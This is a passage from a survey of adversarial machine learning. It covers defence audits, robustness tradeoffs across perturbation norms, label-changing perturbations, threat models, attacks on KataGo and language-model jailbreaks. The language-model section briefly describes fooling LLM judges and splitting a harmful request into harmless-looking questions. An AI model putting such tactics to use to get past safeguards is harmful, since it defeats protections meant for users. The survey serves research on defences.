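The broken defences in the bottom row include Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, and a detector that tests how noise and further attacks affect an input's classification. Adversarial training meets none of the guidelines, but it is one of the eight defences that were not broken.

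This is weak evidence, because Marro himself judged which guidelines each defence meets. As with the audits, the list is not a random sample, and a defence may have survived only because nobody has attacked it properly. Marro expects known techniques to break three of the eight surviving defences, including the only one that meets three guidelines. The table also cannot be used to test the rule against outside information, since all but two of the defences violate it. Marro designed Counter-Attack to meet all four guidelines, but its heuristic version has to be calibrated, and he concedes that calibration can violate the same rule.

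### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

A network trained to withstand one kind of perturbation may have almost no protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this is unavoidable for some tasks.

In their task, each input has one strong coordinate, which usually equals the label (1 or −1), and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak coordinates, each consisting of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by 0.02 towards the label. Their sum is then about 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier can use either the strong coordinate or this sum:

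| Classifier | ℓ∞ attack: each coordinate changes by up to 0.04 | ℓ1 attack: the changes add up to at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the strong coordinate | Almost no effect | Flips the coordinate from 1 to −1 |
| Adds up the weak coordinates | Moves the sum from 200 to −200 | Moves the sum by at most 2 |

No classifier can withstand both attacks. If every weak coordinate of a class 1 input is lowered by 0.04 and the strong coordinate of a class −1 input is flipped, the two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that labels one correctly therefore gets the other wrong. Its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, however much data and computing power the defender has.

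Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are far more complicated, but they found a milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against them. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and one other kind:

| Other kind of change | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on both | Best possible without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
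| ℓ1 changes adding up to at most 2000/255 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Rotation by up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds recovered most of the lost robustness. But when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller ℓ∞ change, the accuracy of the network in the bottom row fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

The choice of norm can also lead researchers to overestimate robustness. On MNIST, networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small ℓ∞ change can't push them over it. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can brighten a few pixels far beyond the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose which pixels. Adversarial training had therefore produced gradient masking, and it did so again when a network was trained against all three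 norms. That network seemed to resist gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% once Tramèr and Boneh included attacks that don't use gradients.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes defences that fail against unfamiliar perturbations as overfitting to the kind used in training. Later papers, including *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), claim better results against several kinds at once.

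### Balls that change the true label

Robust accuracy assumes that every image in the perturbation ball still shows the same thing as the original. If the ball is too large, a network can score well by ignoring changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for altered MNIST digits that people read as a different digit, and asked 40 people to label them. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit:

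| ℓ∞ radius | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The radius of 0.3 is a standard setting for MNIST. If about a fifth of the digits can be changed into another digit within this radius, a classifier that always gave the same label as people would have a measured robust accuracy of at most about 80%. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% at this radius, and AD-CERT later certified 94.0%. Part of this measured robustness therefore comes from classifiers keeping the original label after the digit has changed.

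One defence came with a proof that its accuracy on MNIST was at least 87% at radius 0.4. On the automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid because the network's label does stay the same throughout the ball, but it is a mistake to assume that the correct label does too.

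Shrinking the ball doesn't fully solve the problem, because no norm matches human judgement. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19, yet random noise of the same length, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. They also proved that finding a distance that always agrees with people is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new image, since the image would be closest to the example of its own class.

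This problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where people still recognise most altered images.

### Rules that match few real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty defence papers and found that nearly all used the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small ball. They compared these rules with what attackers might do in practice:

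| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks or sounds ordinary | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera but doesn't alert the guards |
| Any input that carries a required content or payload | Spam or malware |
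| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. Papers often motivate their work with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be easier, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. *Ares* (2022) likewise attributes practitioners' lack of interest to an unmotivating threat model.

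The usual rules also favour attackers in some ways. The attacker often has full knowledge of the network, and the defender can't respond to an attack, whereas the owner of a spam filter can update it every day. A defence that fails under these rules might therefore be good enough for some real systems.

But an unrealistic threat model doesn't explain why defences fail under that same model. Real attackers can usually make larger changes than the norm ball allows, so the restriction makes the defender's task easier, and most defences still failed.

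### Go

An attacker in the board game Go may play any legal move, with no perturbation ball to limit the choice, and succeeds by winning the game. In 2023, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and others found that a weak player could use a "cyclic" attack to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to protect KataGo.

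Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions from cyclic attacks to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues put the program through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat it.
- They replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture was to blame.

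They then trained new attackers, which could query the program's network but not see its weights. The amount of search in the table is the number of steps the program may spend exploring possible continuations before each move:

| Defence | Search per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original attack) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
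| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer is an exception because Tseng and colleagues trained it only briefly and built its attacker by further training an existing one. That further training took less computation than training the transformer. The attack in the second row causes KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the other attacks are versions of the cyclic attack.

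The defences did help in some cases. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds of training won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. But no defence withstood every new attacker.

The nine rounds closely resemble the table with two defences and two attacks. With moderate search, the program usually beat every attacker it had already trained against, but a new attacker could then usually find another weakness. The program lost because the attacker moved last. Computation did not put it at a disadvantage within a round, since finding a new attack took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist it.

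Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing against copies of itself may give the program too little variety, and that it generalises poorly from the attacks it has seen. The cause can't be a badly chosen norm. It also can't be a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because a strong move is strong against every opponent that tries to exploit it.

### Language models

Attackers of language models don't have to stay within a perturbation ball either, and it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones for images.

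An image classifier fails if it gives the wrong label. A language model is supposed to avoid harmful answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. That judge can make mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score nearly perfectly without being effective.

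Attackers can submit any text to a language model, and in some threat models they can also retrain it. Text changes in whole words or parts of words, which makes gradients less useful. People still found better attacks than automated methods did, so defenders can't reliably generate strong attacks to train against the way they can with PGD on images. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

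Some researchers think that language models could be easier to protect, because certain answers, such as instructions for building explosives, are wrong in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little progress against the worst attacks.

The hardness theorems for image classifiers don't carry over directly, because they depend on an exact definition of a successful attack. Without one, a defence can fail simply because its designers and attackers disagree about what it was supposed to prevent.

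### How large the advantage is

The order of play determines who has the advantage, but not how large it is. Replace the wins in the first table with robust accuracies, and add a third defence that works fairly well against both attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Defence 2 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Defence 3 | 75% | 80% | 75% |

A defender who moves second still gets 90%. One who moves first can now choose Defence 3 and get 75%, so moving first costs 15 points instead of 90. In general,

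best worst case when the defender moves first ≤ best result when the defender moves second

and the difference depends entirely on which defences are available. If one defence withstood every attack, the order wouldn't matter.

Defenders continued to publish first while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, so the order of play can't explain that improvement.

People also resist adversarial examples much better than networks do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the gap astonishingly large, since attacks can reduce even a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain. Some adversarial examples can also fool people who see them only briefly.

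The computation an attack requires is another measure of the advantage. Marro calls a defence computationally robust if fooling it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. For Go, Tseng and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to train an attacker that wins at least half its games. The amount needed can't exceed what it took to train the program itself, because an exact copy would win half the time. The new attackers that beat KataGo's defended convolutional networks in more than half of their games needed only 5% to 26% of the computation used to train those networks, though some won that often only when the program searched little.

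The attacker's advantage in Go would disappear if the defender had unlimited computing power. Every position in Go has a best move, so a perfect player could publish its whole strategy and no opponent could exploit it. Computing that strategy is far from feasible, and in this sense KataGo's weakness is computational. But an amateur can resist the cyclic attack without perfect play, by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.
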